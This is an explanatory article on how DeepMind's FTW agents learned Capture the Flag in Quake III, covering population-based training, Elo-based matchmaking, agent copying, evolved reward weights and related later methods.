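# Behaviours that emerged and faded during training of DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents

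## The game, the agents and the changes DeepMind reported

In July 2018 DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence company in London, described software agents that had learned to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the 1999 video game Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how thirty agents trained together as one another's teammates and opponents. DeepMind called the full version the For The Win (FTW) agent. Over about 450,000 games, the agents went from moving randomly to beating experienced human players.

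The researchers also counted how often the agents used particular tactics over one training run. Early on, the agents began waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which the researchers called opponent base camping. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Towards the end, the agents again defended their home base more often.

Whether these changes in tactics make the training unstable depends on what "stable" means. It could mean only that playing strength keeps rising, or at least does not collapse, even if tactics come and go. A stricter standard would require the tactics themselves to settle, so that play looked much the same after 300,000 games as after 400,000. A third would require agents to retain skills, so that an agent that no longer follows its teammate still could, and could still beat a pair of opponents who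 do. Training can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Two agents that stop escorting each other because separate attacks score more have changed their tactics and gained strength, and a count of tactics alone cannot show whether they have lost the ability to escort. When Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that a varied population of players helps to "stabilise training", they were describing the learning process as a whole, which is closest to steady strength and does not imply that tactics stay the same.

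### The rules

A match lasts five minutes, and in training each side had two players. Each team has a base with a flag in it. To score, a player touches the flag at the opposing base to pick it up, carries it home and runs into the team's own flag, which must be in its place for the capture to count. The team with more captures at the end wins.

Each player carries a disc gadget, equivalent to one of Quake's guns, for tagging opponents. A tagged player respawns, returning to their home base after a delay. If they were carrying a flag, it drops to the ground and becomes stray. If a player from the team that owns the flag touches it, it returns to its base immediately. If a player from the other team touches it, they pick it up and can continue the capture.

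Two players are too few to do everything that these rules reward. Someone has to cross the map to fetch the opponents' flag and bring it back, but if both players go, nobody guards the flag at home. Once the opponents have taken that flag, a carrier who arrives home cannot score, and has to avoid being tagged until somebody tags the opposing carrier and touches the dropped flag. Both teams can get stuck this way, each holding the other's flag. Keeping one player at home makes this less likely but leaves only one to attack.

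The second player can also escort the flag carrier. A carrier who is tagged while alone will probably lose the flag for good, since a defender only has to touch it to return it. A teammate close behind can pick it up almost at once, but an escort can't guard the home flag or get into position for the next attack. Alternatively, the second player can camp in the opponents' base and wait for the next flag to appear while the carrier takes the first one home. This saves a journey but leaves both the carrier and the home base unprotected.

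Which of these tactics works best depends on the other players in the match. Guarding a flag that no opponent can yet find wastes one of the team's two players. Escorts matter more when the opponents are good at tagging, and camping is of little use if the camper's teammate keeps getting lost on the way home. In DeepMind's experiment all four players were still learning, so the best tactic could change during training even though the rules stayed the same.

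### What an agent saw and did

An FTW agent had roughly the same view and controls as a human player, but coarser. It received a first-person colour picture of 84 by 84 pixels fifteen times a second. For each picture it chose one action, which the game repeated four times. An action combined six choices: turning (left or right, by a small or a large step, or not at all), looking up or down, stepping sideways, moving forwards or backwards, tagging, and jumping. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 possible actions. Each player made 4,500 decisions in a five-minute match and about two billion over the whole training run, equivalent to a little over four years of uninterrupted play.

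Because their picture and turning were coarse, the agents rarely tagged opponents from far away. They made 0.5% of their tags from more than five map units away, compared with 17% for human players. At close range the agents had the advantage, with faster responses and better aim.

The agents had no access to a map or to the positions of players out of sight, but the screen showed the status of the flags. Teammates could not send each other messages. Each agent ran its own network on its own view, so a pair could divide the work only by using what each saw of the other and of the game. This makes following a teammate harder than it sounds, because the follower has to find its partner in a maze and keep the partner in view.

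The maze was also usually new. For indoor matches, a program laid out rooms and corridors on a square grid, 13 or 17 cells across, and made the second half of the map a reversed copy of the first so that neither team had an advantage. It then rotated the map at random to stop agents from navigating by the painted sky. Outdoor matches took place on hilly terrain with rocks and cacti. The researchers generated 1,000 outdoor maps in advance and kept ten of them for testing, so an agent could meet the same landscape repeatedly. Indoors, memorising a route did not help in the next match, but habits such as waiting in the enemy base or staying near one's own flag could carry over between maps.

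### Learning from rewards and from other learners

The agents learned their tactics through reinforcement learning instead of having them programmed in. In this method, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has seen. In an FTW agent, the policy is a neural network, and learning changes the numbers in that network.

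A setting called the discount factor determines how far ahead such an agent looks by making later rewards count for less. Jaderberg and colleagues set it at 0.99 per step. At fifteen steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about a fifth of an immediate one, and victory at the end of a match is worth practically nothing at the start. This makes it unsurprising that a comparison agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The FTW agents instead learned from events during the match, such as picking up a flag, and training could change how much each event was worth to each agent.

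The other difficulty is the opponents. A single-player task stays the same while the learner improves, but a competitive game needs opponents, and the easiest to obtain are copies of the learner. Training against these copies is called self-play, though according to *historical introduction to self play in reinforcement learning*, people often reserve the term for training in which every player follows the latest version of one policy. Self-play provides opponents that are always about as good as the learner, but each improvement on one side changes what works for the other. The same essay describes experiments by Firoiu with the established reinforcement learning method DQN in a fighting video game. DQN did well against fixed opponents and poorly against opponents that were learning at the same time. This result covers one algorithm in one game, and the essay also cites a case in which a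 different algorithm learned best from self-play, so self-play can cause this problem but does not always do so.

DeepMind's researchers were aware of this risk, writing that self-play methods "can be unstable". To address it, they trained a population of thirty agents, in which each agent met a changing mix of partners and opponents of similar skill. They kept plain self-play, with a single policy controlling all four players, as a baseline. Training in a population made the opposition more varied, but the opponents still kept changing because all thirty agents were learning at once.

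The FTW agent's temporal hierarchy also matters for its tactics. It is a pair of recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. The fast network updates at every step, while the slow one updates at intervals that initially lasted 5 to 20 steps (a third of a second to a little over a second) and that training then adjusted. The slow network's output forecasts what the fast network will represent over the next interval. The fast network takes in each new picture and can depart from the forecast, but training penalises large departures, which favours behaviour that is coherent over time. The two networks also share an external memory, where the agent can store information and look it up later in the match.

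The researchers tested what the hierarchy contributes by removing it. In matches without opponents, on maps the agents had never seen, pairs of full FTW agents averaged 37 flags per match, pairs without the hierarchy averaged 23, and the scripted players that come with Quake III Arena averaged 14. Opponent base camping appeared only in agents that had the hierarchy. So an agent's tactics depend partly on how its network is built, not only on its rewards and opponents.

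### From preprint to journal

The preprint came out in July 2018 together with a post on DeepMind's website. Engadget's *DeepMind AI’s new trick is playing ‘Quake III Arena’ like a human* (2018), dated 3 July, already mentioned agents that followed teammates and camped in enemy bases. It wrongly said that the agents improved through fast and slow matches, apparently a garbled version of the two networks, and that they learned from games against people. Human players took part only in the evaluation.

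The journal *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper in May 2019, and DeepMind updated its post on 30 May. The main addition addressed a complaint about the first version, that the agents might owe their wins to quick reflexes. In the preprint's tournament, which involved 40 people with experience of first-person games, teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two FTW agents. But the agents hit with 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48% for humans, and attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 for humans. In 2018 the researchers had dealt with this by artificially reducing the trained agents' tagging accuracy. With human-like accuracy, the agents won less often, but still more often than humans did.

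For the second version, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of the time against them, as reported in *Capture the Flag*. This is better evidence than the spoiled shots, since the agents had to develop their whole way of playing under the delay. The counts of tactics in the preprint come from agents trained without the delay.

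The researchers asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of FTW agents. On randomly generated maps, the testers won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice. On one complicated map that did not change, they were winning consistently after six hours. They had studied and mapped the agents' favourite routes, and they talked to each other throughout to slip past the agents. This result appears in the supplementary material, and the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum noted that the *Science* paper itself did not describe it. Two testers and one map are a small sample, but the result shows that agents with a high win rate had habits a patient opponent could exploit.

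The training method changed little between the two versions. The *Science* paper still described self-play as potentially unstable and listed the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the method's limitations. In the updated post, DeepMind reported early success with other game modes and with maps used in professional play in the full Quake III Arena. It also described population-based training as part of the foundation of AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II.

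In the preprint, the researchers wrote that the agents had "discovered and discarded" teammate following midway through training. In the updated post, Jaderberg and colleagues attributed the decline in following to the agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. This is consistent with the rules, since an escort duplicates much of the carrier's journey, but the post offers no experiment to support it.

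## How thirty agents trained on one another

An FTW agent's tactics could change during training when its network learned from the matches it played, or when the training system overwrote that network with a copy of a stronger agent's. So if a tactic vanished from the population, the agents may have learned something better, or the system may have overwritten the agents that used it.

### From one match to the next

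For each five-minute match, the system chose a map, then drew one of the thirty agents at random and three more from the remaining twenty-nine, favouring agents about as skilled as the first. It split the four at random into a red and a blue team. The system never picked the same agent twice for the same match, so an agent never played with or against itself, although it could meet another agent that had recently copied its network.

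Jaderberg and colleagues ran 1,920 of these matches in parallel, which made 7,680 player positions, or an average of 256 per agent. After every 100 steps, or just under seven seconds of play, each match sent off a record for each of its four players of what the player had seen and done and what rewards it had received. Each agent had its own learner, a program that collected the records from all of that agent's matches and adjusted its network after every 32. A player produced 45 records in a match, so the learner made an average of about 1.4 adjustments per match, and more than 600,000 over the whole run.

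So many matches ran at once that an agent's network changed about 360 times during a single match. By the time a record of play reached the learner, the network that had produced it was slightly out of date. The learner corrected for this by giving less weight to actions that the current network had become less likely to choose.

The agents also learned separately, even when they played on the same team, and no central program assessed the team's play as a whole. If one agent escorted its teammate home, the escort learned only from its own view and rewards.

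Each agent played 450,000 matches during training, as Wan (2019) also reported. Each match trained four agents, so the population of thirty played about 3.4 million matches in total.

### Ratings and the choice of opponents

To find agents of similar skill, the system gave each one an Elo rating, a number for playing strength fitted to match results. Elo ratings come from chess, where one player faces another. For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If the blue team's total is B and the red team's is R, the expected chance of a blue win is

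P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(B − R)/400))

The researchers fitted the ratings to make the recorded results as likely as possible, counting a draw as half a win. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so the researchers usually fixed the scale by setting one scripted player's rating to 1,000.

If both blue players are copies of agent A and both red players are copies of agent B, A's rating has to be about 74 points higher than B's for blue to have a 70% chance of winning. The two gaps total about 147 points, which the formula converts to 70%. If only one blue player is an A and the other three players are Bs, the total gap is about 74 points and blue's chance falls to about 60%.

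Adding ratings together ignores how well two agents play as a pair. Two agents that mostly attack might do badly together because neither defends, yet both could have earned high ratings alongside partners that do. A single rating per agent also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The system used these ratings to choose the other three players. For each candidate it calculated p, the expected chance that the first agent would beat that candidate, and gave the candidate a weight proportional to

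exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

This is a normal curve centred on an even match. A candidate's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all the candidates. The table shows how quickly the weight falls, where p is the chance that two copies of the first agent would beat two copies of the candidate.

| Expected win rate against the candidate | Rating gap per player | Weight compared with an equal agent |
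|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 35 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 74 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 120 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 191 | 0.06 |

An opponent that an agent beats 70% of the time therefore gets about half the weight of an equally skilled one. The curve is symmetrical, so an opponent that beats the agent 70% of the time gets the same weight. The researchers wanted each match to be uncertain because agents learn little when the result is predictable.

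The preference is strong enough to change which agents play together. If an agent has ten equals in the population and would beat each of the other nineteen 90% of the time, there is only about a 10% chance that the next player is one of those nineteen, even though they make up about two thirds of the candidates.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves this out. In its simplified version, which has one player per team, every agent in the population is an equally likely opponent. In the example above, the nineteen weaker agents would then fill about two thirds of the places. The survey also describes all the policies as sharing one network, whereas in DeepMind's preprint each agent had its own network and learner. The choice of opponents determines which styles of play an agent practises against, and separate networks allow one agent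 to lose a skill that another keeps.

### Replacing weak agents with altered copies

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the copying procedure a year earlier as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns. One example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The best value for a setting often changes during training, so any fixed value may be a poor choice.

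They illustrated this with a small example. The score is 1.2 minus the squares of two numbers that both start at 0.9, so the highest possible score is 1.2, when both numbers are zero. One learner's settings let it shrink only the first number, and another's let it shrink only the second, so each gets stuck at about 0.4. A learner that shrinks the first number and then switches settings to shrink the second can get close to 1.2. Population-based training (PBT) makes such switches possible by copying the network of a learner that is doing well and altering the copy's settings.

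The 2017 experiments compared learners by their scores on a fixed task. A win in Capture the Flag depends on the opponents, so the FTW system compared agents by their Elo ratings instead. At intervals it paired each agent with another chosen at random and estimated the chance that two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. Training matches never put two copies of the same agent on one team, so this estimate relied entirely on the assumption that a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings.

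If one agent did badly enough in the comparison, it copied the better agent's policy, reward weights and learning settings. This erased whatever its own network had learned.

The preprint is unclear about how far apart two agents had to be before one copied the other. It describes copying when an agent's estimated chance of winning was "less than 70%". Read literally, this rule would apply to two equal agents, who each have a 50% chance, yet leave a very weak agent in place whenever the comparison started from a rival with an 80% chance of beating it. That makes little sense. More probably, the weaker agent copied the stronger one when the stronger had at least a 70% chance of winning, which means a gap of about 74 points. Under the literal rule, most comparisons would end in a copy, and the thirty agents would become alike much faster.

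PBT copied the network unchanged and gave each of thirteen reward weights and seven learning settings a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. If these values changed independently, a copy differed from the original in one of the twenty on average, and about a third of copies differed in none. PBT also drew a new value, between 5 and 19 steps, for the interval at which the slow network updates. The agent then trained for 1,000 games before its values could change again.

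Jaderberg and colleagues tracked three settings across the population during training: the learning rate, the weight of the penalty for departing from the slow network's forecast, and the slow network's update interval. At the start, learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.005, a 500-fold difference, and the penalty weight varied 1,000-fold.

Alterations of 20% could shift such values only slowly. The 1,000-game wait limited an agent to about 450 rounds of alteration, in which any one setting would change about 22 times, sometimes up and sometimes down. Reducing a learning rate to a tenth takes ten successive 20% cuts. Most of the early movement in the averages therefore probably came from agents that started with bad values, lost, and copied the values of agents that started with better ones.

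In the matches without opponents, pairs trained by self-play averaged 9 flags, while pairs trained in a population averaged 14. Both groups received Quake's standard points as rewards. But population training introduced more varied partners and opponents, tuned settings and copies of stronger agents all at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the agents' play.

### What copying can do to a tactic

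Reinforcement learning changes how often an agent uses a tactic through many small adjustments, but copying another agent can add or remove the tactic in a single step. Suppose ten of the thirty agents escort their flag carriers, and one of them falls well behind an agent that attacks separately. When it copies the stronger agent, it stops escorting, even if it never learned from its own matches that escorting was a mistake. A handful of such copies could nearly eliminate escorting from the population in a few thousand games. Copying can also spread a tactic that one strong agent has discovered to others that never learned it themselves.

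The system copied whole networks, so it could not pass on one tactic without the others. An agent that wins because it tags well might also camp in the opponents' base, and its copies would inherit both habits even if camping made no difference to its results. A useful tactic can also disappear because the only agent using it is bad at finding its way home. A tactic's popularity is therefore an imperfect guide to its value, particularly just after a burst of copying.

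Copying also means that, over time, all thirty agents descend from fewer and fewer of the original thirty. Each copy ends one agent's line of descent and extends another's, and the system never added new agents trained from scratch. Related agents can diverge again as they learn, but if a skill existed only in a line that has ended, another agent has to rediscover it.

In DeepMind's updated post, Jaderberg and colleagues showed the thirty agents' ratings alongside a "genetic tree" of the copying events. They attributed the agents' behaviours to both reinforcement learning and evolution across the population, but did not separate the two for any particular tactic. The tree could help separate them for teammate following. If agents followed teammates steadily less between copying events, they were learning to do without it. Sudden drops when agents were copied would suggest that agents with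 other habits had replaced the followers.

### No practice against older agents

Every player in a training match came from the population as it was at the start of that match. The researchers saved snapshots of agents from different points in training, but used them to evaluate the agents, not as training opponents.

Each learner also stored up to 1,600 sequences of three observations from its past experience. It used these to train the network to predict rewards, which helps the network recognise important situations. Every match had thousands of steps, so such a small store could not go far back. Training on a few moments from earlier matches is also no substitute for playing against the opponents in them.

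Zhang and colleagues describe several other training methods that deliberately keep old opponents in use. In fictitious self-play, a learner faces all of its earlier versions with equal probability. A variant, δ-uniform self-play, limits the opponents to a chosen share of the most recent versions. Prioritised fictitious self-play uses win rates to favour either the earlier versions that are hardest to beat or those closest to the learner in skill. Favouring similar skill resembles the FTW matchmaking, except that the candidates include past versions.

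If the whole population gave up camping after 200,000 games, a learner using fictitious self-play would still meet campers after 400,000 games and would have to keep beating them. An FTW agent would meet them only if the tactic came back. Its network would keep changing in the meantime, and those changes would not depend on whether it could still beat a camper.

A population of thirty agents can preserve some old tactics by itself, because the agents do not all change at the same time and one that lags behind may still use them. However, the FTW system tended to remove this benefit. If agents with older tactics became weaker, stronger agents met them less often, and the system eventually overwrote them.

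This does not prove that FTW agents lost the ability to beat earlier tactics. A network that has learned to guard a flag on thousands of different maps may cope with a camper it has not met for a long time, but the training did nothing to ensure that it would.

### Greedy selection and later remedies

Besides the difficulty of keeping a population diverse, Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged that PBT, which they had called "inherently greedy" in 2017, favours whichever agents are winning now, regardless of how much the others might improve. In Capture the Flag, splitting the work between attacker and defender might help only once agents do both jobs well. An agent that is partway there could lose to simpler rivals and be replaced before its approach starts to work. The 1,000-game wait gives a newly altered agent some time to learn, but it is only about 0.2% of the training run.

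The learning rate is a clear example of the problem. Reducing it usually brings an immediate gain, but a network that keeps a high rate for longer often ends up better. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that PBT reduced the rate too early on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Networks trained on the schedules PBT found averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

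Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the learners into groups. One group competes on current performance, as in ordinary PBT. The other groups compete on how fast their networks improve. To measure this, separate learners called evaluators train copies of those networks with the next group's settings. A network that is behind can therefore survive if it is improving quickly. With 50 learners (four groups of eight, plus 18 evaluators), FIRE PBT found schedules that reached 76.5%.

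Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, looked instead at how often selection takes place. Frequent selection favours quick gains and fills the population with copies of the same few agents, while infrequent selection wastes a lot of training on poor agents. Their method, MF-PBT, combines both by dividing 32 agents into four groups of eight, which carry out selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. Within each group, altered copies of the best quarter replace the worst quarter.

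Agents can also move between groups. When a group that selects often takes in a better agent from a group that selects less often, it copies both the agent's network and its settings. When a slower group takes in an agent from a faster one, it copies only the network and gives it the settings of its own best agent. This prevents settings that brought quick gains from taking over the groups meant to favour longer-term improvement.

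Doulazmi and colleagues tested MF-PBT on five simulated movement tasks, with seven runs of each. On Walker2D, in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, ordinary PBT scored 3,822 after 50 million steps and only 3,870 after a billion. They also tested random search, in which 32 agents train separately with randomly chosen settings and never copy one another. Its score rose from 3,309 to 7,005 over the same period, and MF-PBT's rose from 3,852 to 9,545. After a billion steps, MF-PBT had the highest score on all five tasks. Ordinary PBT was behind random search on four and about level with it on the fifth.

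In another experiment, more relevant to the question of lost tactics, they gave every agent the same fixed settings, so PBT could only copy networks. On some tasks the population did worse than 32 agents training separately, because copying had concentrated it on one solution before others had time to develop. In the task with a simulated human body, for instance, agents can get stuck running on one leg, because any attempt to change their gait makes them fall and lose points.

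The FTW population was about the same size, with thirty agents, so it could have had the same problem. But it replaced agents under a different rule, and its agents competed against one another. A figure that runs on one leg scores the same whatever the rest of the population does, whereas a Capture the Flag agent with one fixed style faces opponents that are still learning. Once they find a way to beat it, its rating falls and the system can replace it.

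## How each agent's internal rewards were set and changed

The training system used match results to choose which agents to copy, but those results gave an agent very little guidance on how to play. A player makes 4,500 decisions in a five-minute match and then finds out only whether its team won, lost or drew. The result does not show which decisions mattered, or whether the player or its teammate made them.

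### Why the result alone taught nothing

Discounting makes this problem worse. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99 per step, an event ten seconds (150 steps) away counts for 0.99^150, or about 22% of its full value. At the first step of a match, the final result counts for 0.99^4500, or about 2 parts in 10^20. The result's weight stays below 1% until about half a minute before the end.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained some comparison agents by self-play with only a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and these agents learned nothing. Other self-play agents had the same set-up but received Quake's own points for events during the match, and they did learn. The failure therefore came from the lack of frequent rewards rather than from self-play. Early draws probably contributed, since agents that move at random rarely carry a flag home, and every agent gets a reward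 of zero in a match without captures.

A higher discount factor would only partly help. At 0.9999, the result would keep about 64% of its value at the first step, but thousands of good and bad actions would still share the credit for that single result.

### Learning on two levels

The FTW system therefore left the match result out of the agents' rewards and used it to select among reward schemes. Each agent had a table that gave a weight to each of thirteen game events. When one of these events happened, the agent received the corresponding weight as its reward. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's policy to increase the discounted total:

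J_inner(π | w) = E[ Σ γ^t · w(ρ_t) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, w is its table of weights, ρ_t is the event at step t, and γ is the discount factor. The sum runs over the steps of a match, and E is the average over maps, other players and chance. The table stays fixed while the policy learns from it.

The outer level changes the table, together with the learning settings φ, to increase the chance of winning:

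J_outer(w, φ | population) = E[ P(the agent's team wins) ]

In this formula, the agent plays with the policy it has learned from w and φ. The table affects the result only through that policy, so there is no simple way to calculate how a slightly higher reward for tagging would change the win rate. The system instead used trial and selection, in which weaker agents copied the tables and networks of stronger ones with small random changes.

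The FTW system trained agents and changed their reward tables at the same time. Ideally, each new table would get a complete training run before being judged, but a table could change again after only 1,000 games. An agent's rating therefore reflected everything its network had learned, including under earlier tables, so a good table could lose to a worse one whose agent was better trained.

Researchers evolved rewards long before these agents existed. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) describes 1991 work by Ackley and Littman in which simulated creatures inherited a fixed network that produced their rewards. The creatures learned from those rewards during their lives, and mutation changed the network between generations.

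### The thirteen events

The table below lists the events, the sign of each FTW weight, and the points that Quake III Arena awards by default.

| Event | Sign of FTW weight | Quake's default points |
|---|---|---|
| I captured the flag | + | 6 |
| I picked up the flag | + | 1 |
| I returned the flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate captured the flag | + | 5 |
| My teammate picked up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returned the flag | + | 0 |
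| I tagged an opponent who had the flag | + | 2 |
| I tagged an opponent who did not have the flag | + | 1 |
| I was tagged with the flag | − | 0 |
| I was tagged without the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents captured the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents picked up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents returned the flag | − | 0 |

Quake's default points include no penalties, which can encourage bad play. A defender earns 1 point for tagging an opponent who is heading for the flag, but can earn 3 by letting the opponent take the flag first, then tagging them and returning it. A penalty for letting opponents pick up the flag can remove that incentive.

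The discount factor also makes these rewards worth less the later they arrive. When a player picks up the flag and needs twenty seconds to carry it home, the 6 points for the capture are worth only about 0.29 at the moment of the pickup, compared with 1 point for the pickup itself. Rewards for intermediate events therefore strongly influence what an agent learns, even when they are much smaller than the reward for a capture.

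The researchers chose the sign of each FTW weight. Training changed weights only by multiplying them by 1.2 or 0.8, so it could make an event more or less important but could not turn a penalty into a reward. In DeepMind's updated post, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that the agents learned everything from "a single reinforcement signal per match". This is true of the outer level of training, but the agents also benefited from the researchers' choice of thirteen relevant events and of whether to reward or penalise each one.

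The size of each starting weight was random, between 0.1 and 10, with values below 1 as likely as values above it. The preprint's formula does not make clear whether the system drew one number for each agent or a separate number for each of the agent's thirteen weights. If it drew one number per agent, all events would start out equally important to that agent, and agents would differ only in the overall scale of their rewards. If it drew separate numbers, one event's starting weight could be up to a hundred times as large as another's for the same agent.

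Doubling all thirteen reward weights would not change which policy earns the most reward, but it would halve the relative importance of the penalty for departing from the slow network's forecast.

### How three of the weights changed

Jaderberg and colleagues charted three of the thirteen weights over the training run. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. The researchers linked the larger penalty to the return of home base defence.

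This order has a plausible explanation. An unskilled agent can touch the opponents' flag by accident, so a large reward for pickups gives it something to learn from. Once every agent can fetch a flag, pickups no longer separate winners from losers, and stopping the opponents matters more. But the training method could have produced the same changes in several ways, some of which don't require the new weights to be better.

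Small alterations are one possible source, since four increases of 20% multiply a weight by 1.2^4, or about 2.07. But each weight had only a 5% chance of changing in each round, and rounds were at least 1,000 games apart, so four changes would take at least 80,000 games on average, even if all were increases.

Increases and decreases were equally likely, and an increase followed by a decrease leaves a weight at 96% of its original value. Over a full run, any one weight could change about 22 times in a line of agents, and at least 14 of those changes would have to be increases for the weight to double. If selection plays no part, the chance of this is about 14%, so about two of the thirteen weights would be expected to double by luck. The system copied whole agents, so a chance increase in one of a strong agent's weights could spread through the population even if it did not improve that agent's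 results.

Selection among the starting weights could have worked much faster. If the system drew each weight separately, about ten of the thirty agents would have started with a tagging reward of at least 2, twice the median. The weights for any two events in one agent's table would have had a 72% chance of differing by at least a factor of two. If agents with high tagging rewards won more often, a few rounds of copying could then double the population's average tagging reward. In the two-learner example in the 2017 paper on population-based training, Jaderberg and colleagues found that copying produced most of the improvement and random alterations added only a little.

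If the system drew only one number per agent, however, every agent would have started with the same balance between events, and only alterations could have changed it. The large early weight on pickups fits a separate draw for each event better, because alterations would have taken a long time to make one event stand out. But the initial variety would have shrunk as more agents descended from the same few ancestors, so alterations probably explain more of the changes late in training than the initial draws do.

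The chart also shows relative magnitudes, so a weight can appear to rise when it has not changed. Suppose an agent has only three weights: 4 for picking up the flag, 1 for tagging, and 1 for the penalty when opponents capture. Tagging makes up one sixth of the total. If the pickup weight falls to 1, tagging makes up one third, although its own weight is the same. With thirteen weights, a fall in the pickup weight could double tagging's share on its own only if pickup had made up more than half of the total, but the fall could still account for part of the increase.

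The penalty for letting the other team score also grew late in training in DeepMind's simulated football, a quite different game. This makes luck a less likely explanation for the increase, although both projects used similar methods. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents to play two against two, and used match results to evolve the reward weights for scoring, conceding, running towards the ball and moving the ball towards the goal. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again near the end. The researchers concluded that the agents first learned to score and then to defend as well. The reward for running towards the ball quickly lost importance.

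Liu and colleagues also let the discount factor evolve separately for each kind of reward. Agents came to look further ahead for goals and less far for running to the ball. The FTW agents used a discount factor of 0.99 for every event throughout training, so the only way to make a distant capture matter more was to increase its weight. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups the two projects as attempts to make short-term rewards serve a team's long-term success.

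### How much the evolved rewards helped

One of DeepMind's comparisons isolates the effect of the reward scheme fairly well. Agents without the temporal hierarchy were trained in the same way as the population that learned from Quake's default points, except that their rewards evolved. In matches without opponents, pairs of agents with evolved rewards averaged 23 flags, compared with 14 for pairs trained on the default points.

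This large difference does not show that the rewards had to keep changing, because the evolved tables also gave weight to seven events that earn no points in Quake. A fixed table with well-chosen weights for all thirteen events might have done just as well. The test also measured only how well a pair fetched flags, with nobody to tag or defend against.

There is some evidence from other experiments that changing settings during training can itself help. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues used population-based training (PBT) to adjust the learning rate and two other settings while agents trained on tasks in DeepMind Lab, the modified version of Quake in which the FTW agents later played. Agents trained from the start with the values PBT had reached by the end did worse than agents whose settings had changed along the way, so the best final values were not the best ones to start with. The same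 may be true of a reward for picking up the flag, but these experiments did not change the rewards for events in the game.

### Changing goals under a fixed test

An FTW agent's objective changed during training, because the agent was rewarded for one mixture of events early on and a different mixture later. Mixtures were selected by the same rule throughout, under which agents that won more often survived and were copied.

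Because the size of each internal reward can change during training, an agent's total internal reward can't measure its progress. If an agent makes twenty tags in a match and its reward for each tag doubles from 1 to 2, it earns 40 from tagging instead of 20 for the same play. A lower total might likewise come from a smaller pickup reward rather than worse play. To compare agents from different stages of training, researchers need match results or another measure that doesn't depend on the internal rewards.

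Changing an agent's table of reward weights can also change its tactics, even if its opponents stay the same. A tactic that earned a lot of reward under the old weights may earn less under the new ones, and reinforcement learning will then favour another. Copying softened these shifts, because an agent that received a new table also received a network already trained on nearly the same reward weights. The network also took the reward from the previous step as an input.

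The selection rule stayed the same, but it favoured a higher chance of beating the current population, so the play it favoured could change as the other agents improved. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a related point about animals. It calls an animal's reward function aligned with evolution when maximising reward also maximises the animal's fitness. Evolution slowly improves this alignment, but the typical reward function keeps evolving and has "no clear fixed point".

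In Capture the Flag, an agent's win rate may stay the same when its internal rewards improve, because its opponents' rewards may have improved too. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using a fixed set of tasks. An outer loop proposes reward functions and scores them by how well the resulting policies do on validation tasks, including mathematics problems. Average performance rose over successive rounds, both on those tasks and on separate test tasks. Because the tasks did not change, the increase is direct evidence that the rewards improved.

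### Evolving rewards in a simulated ecosystem

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested what happens when rewards must change for a population to survive. He simulated a small world of plants and mobile creatures called Ents, which had to find food and reproduce before they died. The Ents all shared one policy, which kept learning from their combined experience, but each had its own weights for seven kinds of reward: eating, reproduction, pain and four kinds of goods or services that Ents could hold or exchange. Only the weight for pain stayed fixed, which gave the others a constant scale for comparison.

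An Ent inherited its reward weights from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When it became a mother, it compared the rewards it had collected with that record. If it had collected more of one kind than expected, it passed on a higher weight and a higher expectation for that kind, and if it had collected less, it lowered both. Ents whose behaviour led to more offspring therefore had more influence on the next generation's rewards.

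The main test used coins, which were worthless but started with a reward weight of 0.3. Collecting them took time away from eating and reproducing. In preliminary runs with fixed behaviour, populations survived with up to 30 new coins every ten seconds but always died out at 50 or more. Bailey then started with 10 coins every ten seconds and steadily increased the supply, at one of two rates, to well beyond the lethal level.

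| What could change during the run | Populations that survived, slower increase | Populations that survived, faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inherited bodily traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and bodily traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, reward weights and bodily traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

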